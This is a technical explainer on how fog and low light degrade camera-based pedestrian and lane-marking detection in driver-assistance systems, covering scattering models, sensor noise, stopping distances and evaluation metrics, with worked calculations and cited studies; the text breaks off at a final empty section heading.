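# Camera-based driving perception in fog and low light: pedestrian and lane-marking errors, how they are tested and how they are reduced

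## What fog and darkness do to a camera image

Camera-based driving perception is the part of a driver-assistance or automated-driving system that finds other road users and road markings in video images. It supports functions such as automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes without the driver when it predicts a collision, and lane keeping, which steers the car back towards the middle of its lane. An ordinary camera depends on light travelling from the scene to the lens. Fog scatters that light, and at night there is little of it. Either condition can cause the system to miss a pedestrian or misplace a lane line.

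### From the lens to the brakes

The lens forms an image on a sensor, a grid of light-sensitive pixels. Each pixel turns light into electric charge during a short exposure, and electronics convert the charge into a number. A car camera commonly repeats this 20 times a second or more.

Two programs then process each picture. The detector, a trained model, draws boxes around objects and gives each a class (pedestrian, car, cyclist) and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The lane estimator outputs the positions of the painted lines, either as series of points in the image or as curves on the road ahead, measured in metres. Other software tracks the boxes and lines from one picture to the next, calculates distances and speeds, and controls the brakes or the steering. If the detector misses a pedestrian for several pictures in a row and no other sensor detects them, the braking software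 does not respond to that pedestrian.

The system discards every box with a score below a fixed threshold. A pedestrian's box with a score of 0.4 is therefore kept at a threshold of 0.3 but discarded at 0.5. A miss is a pedestrian in the scene for whom the system reports no valid detection, and a false alarm is a reported pedestrian or lane marking that is not there. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, which can make a car brake hard on an empty road.

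Rothmeier and Huber (2021), in *Performance Evaluation of Object Detection Algorithms Under Adverse Weather Conditions*, measured how fog affects detectors' confidence scores. They moved a dummy car away from a camera over 50 m, in clear air and in dense artificial fog, and ran two variants each of four detectors with a threshold of only 0.1. In fog, the scores fell as the dummy receded, and the detector SSD stopped detecting it a little past the middle of the run. Three of the four detectors still placed their boxes accurately for as long as they output any. The misses in this test came mostly from well-placed boxes whose scores fell too low, so the choice of threshold affects any result in fog. The distances do not carry over to pedestrians on a street, because the target was a car alone in the scene.

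Distance does damage even in perfect air, because it shrinks the image of the person:

pixels = focal length in pixels × size ÷ distance

The focal length in pixels expresses how strongly a camera magnifies. A camera with 1,920 pixels across a 65-degree field of view has a focal length of about 1,500 pixels. In its image, an adult 1.7 m tall is 85 pixels high at 30 m, 51 at 50 m and 26 at 100 m. A lane line 15 cm wide is 7.5, 4.5 and just over 2 pixels wide at the same distances. *Pedestrian detection in low-light conditions* (Ghari, Tourani and colleagues, 2024) describes a night-time thermal-camera dataset whose makers class pedestrians of about 80 pixels as near, those between 30 and 80 as medium and those under 30 as far. With the example camera, the far class begins at 85 m for a 1.7 m adult.

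That holds only if the detector processes the image at full size. Rothmeier and Huber reduced their 2-megapixel frames to 800 × 600 before detection, and downscaling reduces the focal length in pixels by the same factor as the image. When the example camera's image is reduced to 800 pixels wide, the adult at 50 m is only 21 pixels tall, and the far class begins at 35 m.

### Fog by day

Fog is a cloud of water droplets, most of them a few micrometres across. The droplets remove part of an object's light from the line of sight. They also scatter daylight from the surroundings into the camera, and this veil brightens the image and lowers its contrast. The standard model, which Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, use to add fog to clear-weather images, puts both effects into one line:

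I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

Here, I is the brightness the camera records at a pixel, and J is the brightness the same pixel would have in clear air. The atmospheric light A is the brightness of fog too deep to see through, which by day is roughly as bright as the sky at the horizon. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera without being scattered or absorbed. It depends on the object's distance d in metres and on the extinction coefficient β, the rate per metre at which fog removes light from a beam. The term A·(1 − t) is the veil.

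Weather services report meteorological visibility V rather than β. V is the distance at which fog reduces the contrast of a black object against the sky to 5% of its original value. Setting exp(−βV) to 0.05 gives βV = 2.996, so β ≈ 3/V. *Measurement of Visibility*, a chapter of the World Meteorological Organization's guide to instruments, shows that under uniform light this is also the distance over which a light beam falls to 5% of its strength, which instruments can measure. The two distances agree less exactly outdoors, and the Met Office's *How we measure visibility* describes the instrument reading as only approximately equivalent to visibility by contrast. The 5% threshold is a convention. Koschmieder, whose 1924 law underlies the model, proposed 2%, which would change a visibility of 100 m to 130 m for the same air.

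For a visibility V of 100 m, β is 0.03 per metre. The transmission is exp(−0.9), or about 41%, at 30 m and exp(−1.5), or about 22%, at 50 m. At 100 m it is 5% by definition. An object seen against the horizon sky keeps the same percentage of its contrast, because subtracting A from both sides of the model gives I − A = (J − A)·t.

| Visibility V | β per metre | Contrast left at 30 m | at 50 m | at 100 m |
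|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.06 | 17% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 100 m | 0.03 | 41% | 22% | 5% |
| 165 m | 0.018 | 58% | 41% | 17% |
| 400 m | 0.0075 | 80% | 69% | 47% |
| 1,000 m | 0.003 | 91% | 86% | 74% |

The three rows with the densest fog match the fog levels in *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset. The other two rows are the visibility limits in two definitions of fog. Meteorologists call it fog when visibility is below 1 km (*Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, 2017), while the French road standard sets the limit at 400 m (Ben-Daoued, Bernardin and Duthon, *A Comparative Review of the SWEET Simulator*, 2024). A claim that a system "works in fog" can therefore refer to conditions that leave as much as 86% of the contrast at 50 m or as little as 5%.

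Published fog parameters need the same caution. *Lost in Fog* (2026), a robustness test of driving models, assigns a scattering coefficient of 0.3 to a visibility of about 500 m and 0.7 to about 100 m. If the coefficient is β per metre, 0.3 would mean a visibility of 10 m. No other length unit fits both values, because the coefficient rises 2.3-fold while the visibility falls fivefold. A tester who wants to reproduce a fog level should ask for V, or for β with its unit, and check one against the other if both are available.

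Pedestrians rarely appear against the sky, and against the road they lose more contrast than the table suggests. If A is 1, the road's brightness is 0.3 and that of a pedestrian in dark clothes is 0.1, the pedestrian is 67% darker than the road in clear air. At 50 m in fog with V = 100 m, the difference in brightness shrinks to 22% of its clear-air value. The veil also raises the road's brightness from 0.3 to 0.84, so the pedestrian is only 5% darker than the road. If A corresponds to grey level 200, the difference falls from 40 grey levels in clear air to 9 at 50 m and 2 at 100 m.

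Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019), in *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving*, placed panels that reflect 5%, 50% and 90% of the light in a fog chamber and filmed them with a car camera under the test car's high beams. As the fog thickened, the brightest panel darkened, the darkest one brightened and the middle one stayed about the same. The scattering model fitted the measured brightness well over the range that the headlights lit, but it needed a separate extinction coefficient for the veil because the beams did not light the whole path evenly.

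The simple model assumes uniform fog, which *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* calls a strong assumption, and it treats each pixel separately, so it produces no blur. *SWEET* (Ben-Daoued, Duthon and Bernardin, 2023) compared it with a simulator that traces individual light paths through fog with a visibility of 20 m. The simple model made daytime images too bright and kept edges sharp, while the light-path simulation softened them, as real fog photographs do. In the street scene, two pedestrians remained partly visible under the simple model but disappeared in the fuller simulation. In the country-road scene, the simple model hid a car ahead that the fuller simulation left visible. The simple model therefore does not reliably err towards making objects harder to see. *SWEET* had no real photographs of the same scenes to check these results against, and its real fog had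 a visibility of 156 m, not 20 m. The simple formula is good enough for estimating contrast but much weaker as a substitute for a real image, a problem that comes up again with synthetic fog.

### Darkness

On a clear night, pedestrians are hard for a camera to see because little light reaches them. Away from street lamps, that light comes from the headlights, whose beam spreads as it travels. The light reaching a surface that faces the car, in lux, equals the headlights' intensity in that direction, in candela, divided by the square of the distance in metres. At 10,000 candela, a pedestrian receives 4 lux at 50 m and 1 lux at 100 m, compared with about 10,000 lux under an overcast daytime sky. Dark clothing reflects about a tenth of the light it receives. *Impacts of Fog Characteristics, Forward Illumination, and Warning Beacon Intensity Distribution* (Bullough and Rea, 2016) uses this value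 as typical of pedestrians.

Doubling the distance therefore cuts the light each pixel receives from the pedestrian to a quarter. By the projection rule, it also cuts the number of pixels the pedestrian covers to a quarter, so the total light the camera collects from the person falls to a sixteenth.

Photons arrive at random moments, which sets a noise limit that no lens or software can remove. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the count varies from one picture to the next by about √N. The signal-to-noise ratio, which is the strength of the image signal divided by its random variation, is therefore N/√N, or √N. Reducing the light from 10,000 photons to 100 lowers the ratio from 100 to 10.

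The camera's electronics also add noise when they read out a pixel. *Imaging through fog using quadrature lock-in discrimination* (2021) describes a scientific camera whose pixels each hold up to 30,000 electrons (one per registered photon) and whose readout adds a random error of 2.8 electrons. A full pixel has a signal-to-noise ratio of 173. If a headlit surface at 50 m yielded 400 electrons, the ratio would be nearly 20. The same surface at 100 m would yield 100 electrons and a ratio just under 10. At 10 electrons the ratio is 2.4, compared with 3.2 if photon noise were the only noise.

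The camera can respond in two ways, and each has a drawback. One is a longer exposure, which collects more photons but blurs anything that moves across the picture during that time. With a focal length of 1,500 pixels and an exposure of 30 milliseconds, the camera blurs a pedestrian crossing at 1.5 m/s, 30 m ahead, over about 2 pixels. If the car is turning at 10 degrees a second, everything in the picture blurs over about 8 pixels, which is more than the width of a lane line at 30 m. The frame rate also limits the exposure, to 50 milliseconds at 20 pictures a second.

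The camera can instead keep the exposure short and raise the gain, which multiplies the weak signal electronically. This brightens the picture, but it amplifies the noise along with the signal and recovers no lost photons. *Lost in Fog* imitates this noise by adding random noise to daylight images, with a standard deviation of 10 for ordinary read noise and 70 for severe low-light gain. Adding noise of one fixed strength is a rough imitation, since real photon noise varies with the brightness of each pixel.

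Fog reduces contrast with distance, while darkness reduces signal, so they need different remedies. By day in the fog of the earlier example, a road pixel might collect 20,000 electrons. The dark pedestrian at 50 m differs from it by 5%, or about 1,060 electrons, against noise of about 140. On a clear night, the road pixel might collect 100 electrons and the pedestrian 33. The contrast is the full 67%, but the difference is only 67 electrons, against noise of about 10. Per pixel, the two pedestrians stand out from the noise about equally well. More light from lamps, a wider aperture or a longer exposure helps at night, but it doesn't improve contrast in daytime fog, because J and A rise together. In such fog, software can stretch the remaining contrast, or a detector can learn to work with less of it, but noise limits both methods. At 100 m, the difference is only about 200 electrons against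 the same noise of 140, and stretching it mostly amplifies the noise.

### Fog at night

At night, headlight light crosses the fog on its way to the pedestrian and again on its way back, so the share that survives is exp(−2βd). With V = 100 m, that is 17% from 30 m and 5% from 50 m, compared with 41% and 22% in daylight fog. This loss is in addition to the falloff with the square of distance. WMO defines night visibility as the distance at which an observer could see a black object if the general illumination rose to daylight level, so V depends only on the air and is the same by day and night in the same fog.

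Headlights also create a veil of scattered light in fog, because droplets just ahead of the car, where the beam is strongest, scatter some of it back towards the lens. A brighter beam can therefore lower contrast even though it lights the target better. Gallen, Cord and colleagues (2015), in *Nighttime Visibility Analysis and Estimation Method in the Presence of Dense Fog*, calculated when high beams become worse than low beams for seeing a grey square 18 cm wide that reflects 8% of the light. Below a meteorological visibility of about 100 m, high beams reveal the square at a shorter distance than low beams do. Between 100 and 300 m, high beams are the better choice, though they reveal the square at a shorter distance than low beams do in clear air. The calculation uses the contrast threshold of a young driver's eye. A camera has a different threshold, so the 100 m figure may shift, but the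 scattered light reaches a windscreen camera in much the same way.

In fog, where headlights send their light matters more than how intense they are. Bullough and Rea simulated a dark target 100 m ahead, beside a flashing work-zone beacon, with headlights of 30,000 and then 100,000 candela in an otherwise identical beam. The stronger headlights raised the target's contrast at visibilities of 200 m and 600 m, but at 50 m they lowered it from between 0.06 and 0.09 to 0.02. The 50 m result is doubtful, because making the same beam 3.3 times as intense should increase the light from the target and the backscatter by the same factor. The simulated backscatter does grow roughly 3.3-fold at 200 m and 600 m, but it grows fivefold at 50 m. This may be a numerical artefact, as only about six millionths of the light would survive the trip to the target and back at that visibility. Bullough and Rea found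 that a driver could not see the target in the 50 m fog with either setting. A safer argument against high beams in dense fog is that their aim sends more light into the fog along the line of sight.

Other cars' headlights degrade the image more. In the fog chamber, Bijelic and colleagues added an oncoming car with its high beams on, in fog with a visibility of 50 to 60 m. Scattering spread each lamp into a large glowing blob, and the contrast between the three reflectance panels vanished quickly beyond about 15 m from the camera. The daytime model cannot produce such halos. When Ben-Daoued and colleagues applied it to a night street, it darkened the whole picture and almost entirely removed the light of a street lamp, which the fuller simulation largely preserved.

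Droplet size may also matter, but the evidence conflicts. At a visibility of 100 m, the formula that Gallen and colleagues use for the headlight veil gives about three times as much backscattered light for radiation fog, which forms as the ground cools and has small droplets, as for advection fog, which drifts in on moist air and has larger droplets. Bijelic and colleagues produced both kinds in their chamber and found similar losses of contrast, within their error bars, though only at visibilities below 60 m and on panels a few metres away. Gallen, Hautière and Dumont (2010), in *Static Estimation of the Meteorological Visibility Distance in Night Fog with Imagery*, had already concluded that extinction alone does not characterise night fog well enough to control adaptive headlights. A night test that records only V may therefore be hard to repeat. The record should also include at least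 the kind of fog, the beam setting and every other lamp in view.

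## Setting the required detection distance and the measures of error

Fog and darkness shorten the distance at which a camera can detect a pedestrian or a lane line. The detection distance a car needs depends on its speed and brakes, so a tester should work out this distance before choosing a measure of error.

### The distance needed to stop

After the camera first captures a detectable pedestrian, the car keeps its speed for a response time τ, while the software confirms the detection and the brakes build up force. It then slows at a deceleration a. Braking from speed v takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so it covers v²/(2a) metres. The total is

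d = v·τ + v²/(2a)

with v in metres per second. Reasonable values for an automatic system on a dry road are τ = 0.5 s and a = 7 m/s². At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the car needs 6.9 + 13.8 = 21 m. At 100 km/h it needs 13.9 + 55.1 = 69 m, because doubling the speed quadruples the braking term.

In daytime fog with a visibility V of 50 m, about 29% of an object's contrast remains at 21 m, but only 1.6% at 69 m. A dark pedestrian who differs from the road by 40 grey levels in clear air differs by about 12 at 21 m and by less than one at 69 m. Driving at 100 km/h in that fog is unsafe with an ordinary camera, whichever detector is used. At night, when headlight light crosses the fog twice, the remaining shares fall to 8% at 21 m and 0.03% at 69 m.

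A slower response or a slippery road makes the requirement harder to meet. The table uses an assumed response time of 1.5 s for a driver who has to react to a warning. For slippery roads, it uses the coefficient of adhesion k, which limits deceleration to k × 9.81 m/s². The UN brake regulation for passenger cars, No. 13-H, covers values of k from 0.2 to 0.8 in its rules on sharing braking between the axles.

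| Case | Distance at 50 km/h | Contrast left, V = 50 m | Distance at 100 km/h | Contrast left, V = 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.5 s, a = 7 m/s² | 21 m | 29% | 69 m | 1.6% |
| τ = 1.5 s, a = 7 m/s² | 35 m | 13% | 97 m | 0.3% |
| τ = 0.5 s, k = 0.4 | 32 m | 15% | 112 m | 0.1% |
| τ = 0.5 s, k = 0.2 | 56 m | 3% | 211 m | under 0.001% |

The half-second leaves little time even for a machine. Regulation 13-H requires a car to stop from 100 km/h within 70 m, based on the formula 0.1v + 0.0060v², with v in km/h. In metres and seconds, this corresponds to τ = 0.36 s and a = 6.43 m/s². The regulation measures the distance from the moment the driver presses the pedal, so the 0.36 s covers only the brakes. A car that only just passes would have 0.14 s of the half-second left for perception, which is fewer than three frames at 20 frames per second. If its software needs 0.5 s in addition to the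 brakes' 0.36 s, the car needs 84 m to stop.

The UN rules for automated lane keeping, quoted in Law Insider's *Forward detection range Sample Clauses*, require a forward detection range of at least 46 m for speeds up to 60 km/h. The minimum ranges for higher speeds are based on a deceleration of 5 m/s². At that rate, braking from 60 km/h takes 28 m and leaves 18 m, or 1.1 s of travel, for everything else. That is more than the half-second allowed above, although MarkLines, which carries the regulation, describes its use on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The US standard described in Fleet Equipment's *NHTSA finalizes AEB rule for light-duty trucks; heavy-duty rule being finalized* requires automatic braking for pedestrians at up to 45 mph (72 km/h), where the formula gives 39 m.

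These distances start at the front bumper. The US standard (published in the eCFR) also measures the gap to the pedestrian dummy from the car's frontmost plane. A windscreen camera is perhaps 2 m further back, so its detection range must be that much longer than the formula gives. Solving the formula for v gives the highest safe speed for a known detection distance.

### Look-ahead for lane keeping

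A lane-keeping system needs the lane's path for the next few seconds of travel. At speed v, a look-ahead time T corresponds to a distance L = v·T. Assuming T = 2 s for illustration, L is 28 m at 50 km/h and 56 m at 100 km/h.

On a broken line, about three-quarters of that distance has no paint. FHWA's *Markings* (2023), the road-marking chapters of the US Federal Highway Administration's manual, recommends 10-foot (3.05 m) dashes with 30-foot (9.14 m) gaps, so the pattern repeats every 12.2 m. The 28 m stretch contains two or three whole dashes and the 56 m stretch four or five, depending on where the car is in the pattern.

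The far dashes also cover few pixels. With the earlier example camera (focal length 1,500 pixels) mounted 1.3 m above the road, a dash that starts 10 m ahead is about 46 pixels tall. One that ends 56 m ahead is about 2 pixels tall, because the camera sees it almost edge-on.

Fog hides these far dashes first. Suppose a lane estimator needs 10% of the paint's clear-air contrast. In fog with V = 50 m, it can detect paint only up to 38 m away, which leaves two or three dashes instead of four or five. At 100 km/h, the look-ahead time falls from 2 s to 1.4 s. A curve that begins beyond 38 m does not affect the estimate.

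### Scores for pedestrian detection

To score a detector, a tester compares its boxes with the true boxes, which people usually draw by hand. The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box with an IoU of at least 0.5 usually counts as a true positive (TP). Misses count as false negatives (FN) and false alarms as false positives (FP). From the counts follow

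recall = TP ÷ (TP + FN)

miss rate = FN ÷ (TP + FN) = 1 − recall

precision = TP ÷ (TP + FP)

All three depend on the confidence threshold, so a miss rate means little without the false alarms at the same setting.

Average precision summarises all thresholds. The tester lowers the threshold step by step, plots precision p against recall r and takes the area under the curve:

AP50 = ∫ p(r) dr, for r from 0 to 1

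The 50 in AP50 stands for an IoU threshold of 0.5, and mAP50 is the mean of AP50 over all classes. AP50:95 averages AP over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

For a braking system, mAP50 has several weaknesses. A car runs at one confidence threshold, and a detector with a good area under the curve may still miss many pedestrians at that threshold. Because mAP50 averages over classes, good results for cars can offset poor ones for pedestrians. The IoU limit also makes small position errors matter more for distant people. A sideways shift of a third of a box's width reduces the IoU to 0.5, so a box 10 pixels wide, about right for an adult at 100 m, fails when it is 4 pixels off. It is then counted as both a miss and a false alarm, although it might have been good enough to start braking.

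Detection distance can be set directly against the stopping distance, but it needs a rule for "reliably". A strict version is

D = the greatest x for which recall stays at or above p at every distance up to x

where the tester fixes p, perhaps at 90%, and uses the confidence threshold of the system in the car. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) applies a similar idea to a stop sign partly hidden by a person. At 25 mph it sets the stopping distance at 19 m and the confidence threshold at 0.75. The mean confidence passed the threshold too late for the car to stop, and the study classes the run as unsafe.

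### Scores for lane markings

The CULane benchmark, a set of labelled road images, treats a lane line as a stripe 30 pixels wide in an image 1,640 pixels wide. An estimated line is correct if its stripe and the true one have an IoU above 0.5. For two parallel stripes, that allows an offset of just under 10 pixels. Lane F1 is then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)

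The older TuSimple benchmark scores points along each line:

accuracy = correctly estimated points ÷ true points

with both counts summed over all clips. A point is correct if it lies within 20 pixels of the true one, and a line counts as found if at least 85% of its points are correct. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) objects that nothing justifies either limit. It argues that a car can stay centred when the estimated lines are more than 20 pixels off, provided they run parallel to the real ones. That holds if the two errors cancel, but if both lines shift to the same side, the car follows them off centre. The paper's other point is stronger: steering depends above all on the two lines of the car's own lane.

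A limit set in pixels also allows a larger error at greater distances. In an image 1,280 pixels wide with the example camera's field of view, 20 pixels correspond to 20 cm at 10 m and to 1 m at 50 m. A car 1.8 m wide, centred in a lane 3.5 m wide, has 85 cm to spare on each side.

Lateral error avoids this problem by measuring in metres:

e(x) = estimated sideways position − true sideways position, at distance x ahead

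A report should give the lateral error at several distances, with the mean and the largest errors listed separately. Errors of 30 cm that alternate between left and right largely disappear when software smooths the estimate over time, but a constant 30 cm error moves the car sideways. The report should also give the share of images with no estimate, because an estimator that drops distant lines in fog would otherwise appear to have improved.

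*Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (Sato, 2022) proposes end-to-end lateral deviation, a score that measures how far a car strays sideways when it steers by the detected lines. The usual accuracy and F1 scores had correlations of −0.55 or lower with it, and Sato concludes that some recent gains on benchmarks may have made driving worse. But because the new score measures an error, a negative correlation would ordinarily mean that better benchmark scores went with smaller deviations. The figure supports Sato's conclusion only if one of the two scales is reversed, which is worth checking before relying on it.

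### How an average can hide a dangerous error

Suppose a test contains 80 pedestrians within 20 m and 20 pedestrians between 20 and 70 m. A detector that finds 95% of the near group and 40% of the far group has an overall recall of 84%. At 100 km/h, whether the car can stop in time depends on detecting the far group, and the detector misses 60% of it. Fog widens the gap between the groups. In the CARLA driving simulator, *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) found that a pedestrian detection score fell with both distance and fog intensity.

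Averages also leave out the order of the misses. If a camera takes 100 pictures at 20 a second and the detector misses the pedestrian in 20 of them, recall is 80% whether the misses are scattered or fall in a single one-second block. Tracking software can bridge single gaps, but the block is far more dangerous if it starts just as the car reaches its stopping distance. If detection comes s metres too late and the car can still brake, it hits the pedestrian at a speed of √(2a·s), where a is the car's deceleration. At 50 km/h, a delay of one picture uses up 0.7 m and leads to an impact at about 11 km/h. A delay of a full second uses up 13.9 m of the 21 m available. The remaining 6.8 m is less than the car travels during its response time, so it hits the pedestrian at 50 km/h without braking.

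Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, built a measure that takes account of both distance and unsteady detection. For each picture they multiply the best box's IoU by its confidence, which gives a quality score y. They fit a smooth curve to y against distance for the mean, and estimate the spread separately in each stretch where it is roughly constant. Assuming a normal distribution around the curve, they define

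PCD = max { x : P(y > y_thres) > p_thres }

or the greatest distance x at which the score exceeds a quality limit with more than a chosen probability. With y_thres = 0.3 and p_thres = 0.9, a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2 give a probability of 93%, which passes. A standard deviation of 0.3 gives 84%, which fails at the same mean. Averaging PCD over many pairs of limits gives a single figure, aPCD.

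Because the definition takes the maximum distance, a detector that fails at 30 m and recovers at 60 m could still receive a PCD of 60 m. Jiang and colleagues also recommend low values, about 0.1 to 0.3, for both the quality limit and p_thres when the task is emergency braking for pedestrians. A low quality limit makes sense for this task because a weak early detection is better than none, but a low p_thres does not, because it accepts distances at which the system fails in most pictures.

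The data come from driving a car with cameras, radar and lidar towards a red saloon car and a dummy pedestrian on the Virginia Smart Roads, a test track with rain towers. The 1,231 camera images cover distances from 4 to 250 m, measured by differential GPS, in clear daylight, rainy daylight, rainy night and rainy night with streetlights. None were taken in fog or on a dry night. The paper's main text gives a rain rate of 64 mm/h, but its supplement gives 20 and 40 mm/h, so the results cannot be tied to one intensity. The dummy wore a plastic poncho in every run, and pilot tests found that the poncho made it easier to see.

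Five general-purpose detectors, without extra training on these images, achieved the following aPCD for the pedestrian, in metres:

| Detector | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night, streetlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 25.3 | 18.7 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Grounding DINO | 22.4 | 12.6 | 14.1 | 10.2 |
| DyHead | 22.4 | 20.8 | 10.1 | 5.5 |
| YOLOX | 13.5 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| GLIP | 27.4 | 34.5 | 24.2 | 13.6 |

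For the saloon car in clear daylight, the same detectors reached 60 to 105 m. All five did worse on the pedestrian with streetlights on than off, but four of them did better on the car. Five other models, which outline objects pixel by pixel, scored 0 m for the pedestrian on the rainy night with streetlights off and 0.6 to 5 m with them on. The tests used only one dummy, so these results are weak evidence about streetlights in general.

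On the rainy night, Grounding DINO and GLIP had the same ordinary score for pedestrians, an AP50 of 0.190, but their aPCDs were 14 m and 24 m. GLIP's 0.190 combined 0.93 for pedestrians who appeared medium-sized in the image and 0.04 for those who appeared small. AP50 also depends on how far away the pedestrians in the test images are. Their median distance was 106 m in clear daylight and 156 m in rainy daylight, so AP50 could be lower in the rain even if rain had no effect on the detectors.

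An aPCD averages over strict and lenient rules, so it cannot be subtracted from a stopping distance. Even so, only GLIP's figure on the rainy night exceeds the 21 m a car needs to stop from 50 km/h on a dry road. At an adhesion of 0.4, the car would need 32 m.

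## How fog causes missed pedestrians

In fog, a detector often places a box correctly around a pedestrian but gives it such a low confidence score that the system discards it. The car then brakes late for that person or does not brake at all. Low contrast and small size in the image both lower the score, and a detector trained only on clear-weather images performs worse with either.

### From weak edges to a discarded box

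Suppose a pedestrian 1.7 m tall in dark clothes stands on the road by day, in fog with V = 50 m. The example camera has a focal length of 1,500 pixels and sits 1.3 m above the road. As before, the clothes have a brightness of 0.1, the road 0.3 and the fog 1, where a brightness of 1 corresponds to grey level 200.

| Distance from the camera | 20 m | 40 m | 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height in the full image | 128 pixels | 64 pixels | 43 pixels |
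| Height in an image reduced to 640 pixels wide | 43 pixels | 21 pixels | 14 pixels |
| Contrast left | 30% | 9% | 3% |
| Difference between feet and road, in grey levels | 12 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| Difference between head and fog behind it, in grey levels | 54 | 16 | 5 |
| Highest speed from which the car can still stop | 46 km/h | 71 km/h | 91 km/h |

The speeds assume a response time of 0.5 s, a deceleration of 7 m/s² and a camera 2 m behind the front bumper.

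A pedestrian's feet fade before the head because they appear against road that is almost the same distance away and seen through almost the same amount of fog. The head appears against deep fog, which is as bright as the sky. The earlier comparison between a pedestrian and the road therefore applies to the lowest part of the body, and a dark figure's upper body stands out better than that comparison implies.

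The first layers of a detector compute weighted sums over small patches of pixels, with weights that make the sum large at an edge. The sum shrinks as contrast falls, so at 40 m an edge produces about 9% of its clear-air response. At 60 m the shoes differ from the road by about 1 grey level, which is no more than the random noise in a single pixel under the earlier assumptions.

Deeper layers combine edges into shapes, on coarser and coarser grids. In a typical YOLO detector, a fast and widely used type, the finest output grid has one cell for every 8 × 8 pixels of input. In the reduced image, the pedestrian is about five cells tall at 20 m, fewer than three at 40 m and fewer than two at 60 m. The detector therefore has fewer edges to combine when the pedestrian is farther away, and fog makes each edge weaker.

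At 60 m the image still contains some trace of the pedestrian. The body covers several hundred pixels of the full image, and averaging over them would raise a faint difference above the noise. However, a detector trained on clear images has weights suited to strong edges.

The results in *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (Chaar and Weidl, 2026) allow a rough estimate of how much this unfamiliarity lowers recall. Chaar and Weidl added synthetic fog to images from the Waymo driving dataset, trained the detector YOLOv12m separately on clear images and on each of four fog densities, and tested every version on every density. The version trained on clear images had a recall of 0.363 in clear air, which fell to 0.276 at V = 100 m, 0.196 at 50 m, 0.123 at 33 m and 0.076 at 25 m. The best fog-trained version reached 0.254 at 25 m, so training on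 fog recovered 0.178 of the 0.287 lost, or about 60%.

That share is probably too high for real fog, because the fog in the training and test images came from the same formula. The figures also combine all object classes within 100 m, so the share for pedestrians alone may differ.

In *FogTTA*, Abedi, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a smaller difference for people. They tested the detector RF-DETR on Foggy Cityscapes, a set of German street images with synthetic fog. The average precision for persons was 52.7% after training on clear images and 57.1% after training on foggy ones. The fog in this dataset is thin. *FogDrive* lists the three fog levels as visibilities of about 600, 300 and 150 m. Even the densest leaves 45% of the contrast at 40 m, compared with 9% in the example.

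Denser fog seems to widen the gap between the two kinds of training. In a master's thesis at the University of Illinois, *Quantifying the impact of fog on autonomous driving object detectors*, Kore (2023) measured the accuracy and confidence of detectors on road images with several levels of synthetic fog. Kore also fine-tuned a detector on the task, and its "persistence in correctly identifying vehicles" exceeded that of existing detectors by 4.69% in light fog, 13.38% in medium fog and 23.65% in heavy fog. These percentages are for vehicles and do not transfer to pedestrians, and the thesis's abstract gives no visibility for the three fog levels. In Chaar and Weidl's figures, the gain in recall also grows as fog thickens, from 0.061 at V = 100 m to 0.178 at 25 m.

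YOLOv3, an older detector used in several fog studies, scores a possible pedestrian by multiplying the probability that a box contains any object by the probability that the object is a person. If both probabilities are 0.9, the score is 0.81. If fog lowers both to 0.7, the score falls to 0.49, and a system with a threshold of 0.5 discards the box.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) measured this last step for small drones in synthetic fog. As the fog thickened, confidence and recall fell, but the remaining correct boxes still had a mean overlap (IoU) of about 0.75 with the true ones. Rothmeier and Huber also saw accurate boxes in chamber fog. The drone figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true one enough, so the average leaves out boxes that fog displaced badly.

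### Which errors delay braking

In a complete miss, no box for the pedestrian passes the threshold before the car arrives, so the camera never triggers the brakes. Late detection is more common, because the pedestrian looks larger and gains contrast as the car approaches. If the score in the example first passes the threshold at 20 m from the camera, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs 21 m to stop but has only 18 m between its bumper and the pedestrian, whom it hits at about 22 km/h. A first detection at 40 m would have left ample room to stop. Benchmarks that score images one by one record a late detection as misses in the distant images and successes in the near ones, with no separate category for it.

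A badly placed box can also delay braking, even when a benchmark counts it as correct. Some camera systems estimate distance from the lower edge of the box, where the feet meet the road:

distance = focal length in pixels × camera height ÷ pixels between the horizon and the feet

For the pedestrian at 40 m, the feet are 49 pixels below the horizon. If the detector misses the faint shoes and ankles and the box ends 20 cm above the ground, its lower edge is 41 pixels below the horizon, and the formula gives 47 m. The box still has an IoU of 0.88 with the true one, far above the usual threshold of 0.5. If the error persists as the car approaches, the brakes engage too late. A system that measures distance with radar or a second camera depends less on the box's lower edge.

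*What's in the Black Box?* (2022), a study of why detectors miss objects, starts from TIDE, an error scheme that distinguishes objects with no usable detection, poorly placed boxes and boxes with the wrong class. The study found that what TIDE counts as placement errors came mainly from the part of the detector that assigns classes. For example, a detector may compute a well-placed box but score it too low and keep a worse one nearby. Testers who see displaced boxes in fog should therefore check the discarded boxes before blaming the part of the detector that places them.

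The effect of a wrong class on braking depends on the braking software. *CD-FKD* (2026) reported that fog increases confusion between buses and trucks and between bicycles and motorcycles. These errors matter little if the car brakes for both classes. A pedestrian misclassified as a cyclist would probably still trigger the brakes, although the software might predict the wrong path. The car might not brake at all for a pedestrian misclassified as a roadside post.

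### Measurements in real fog droplets

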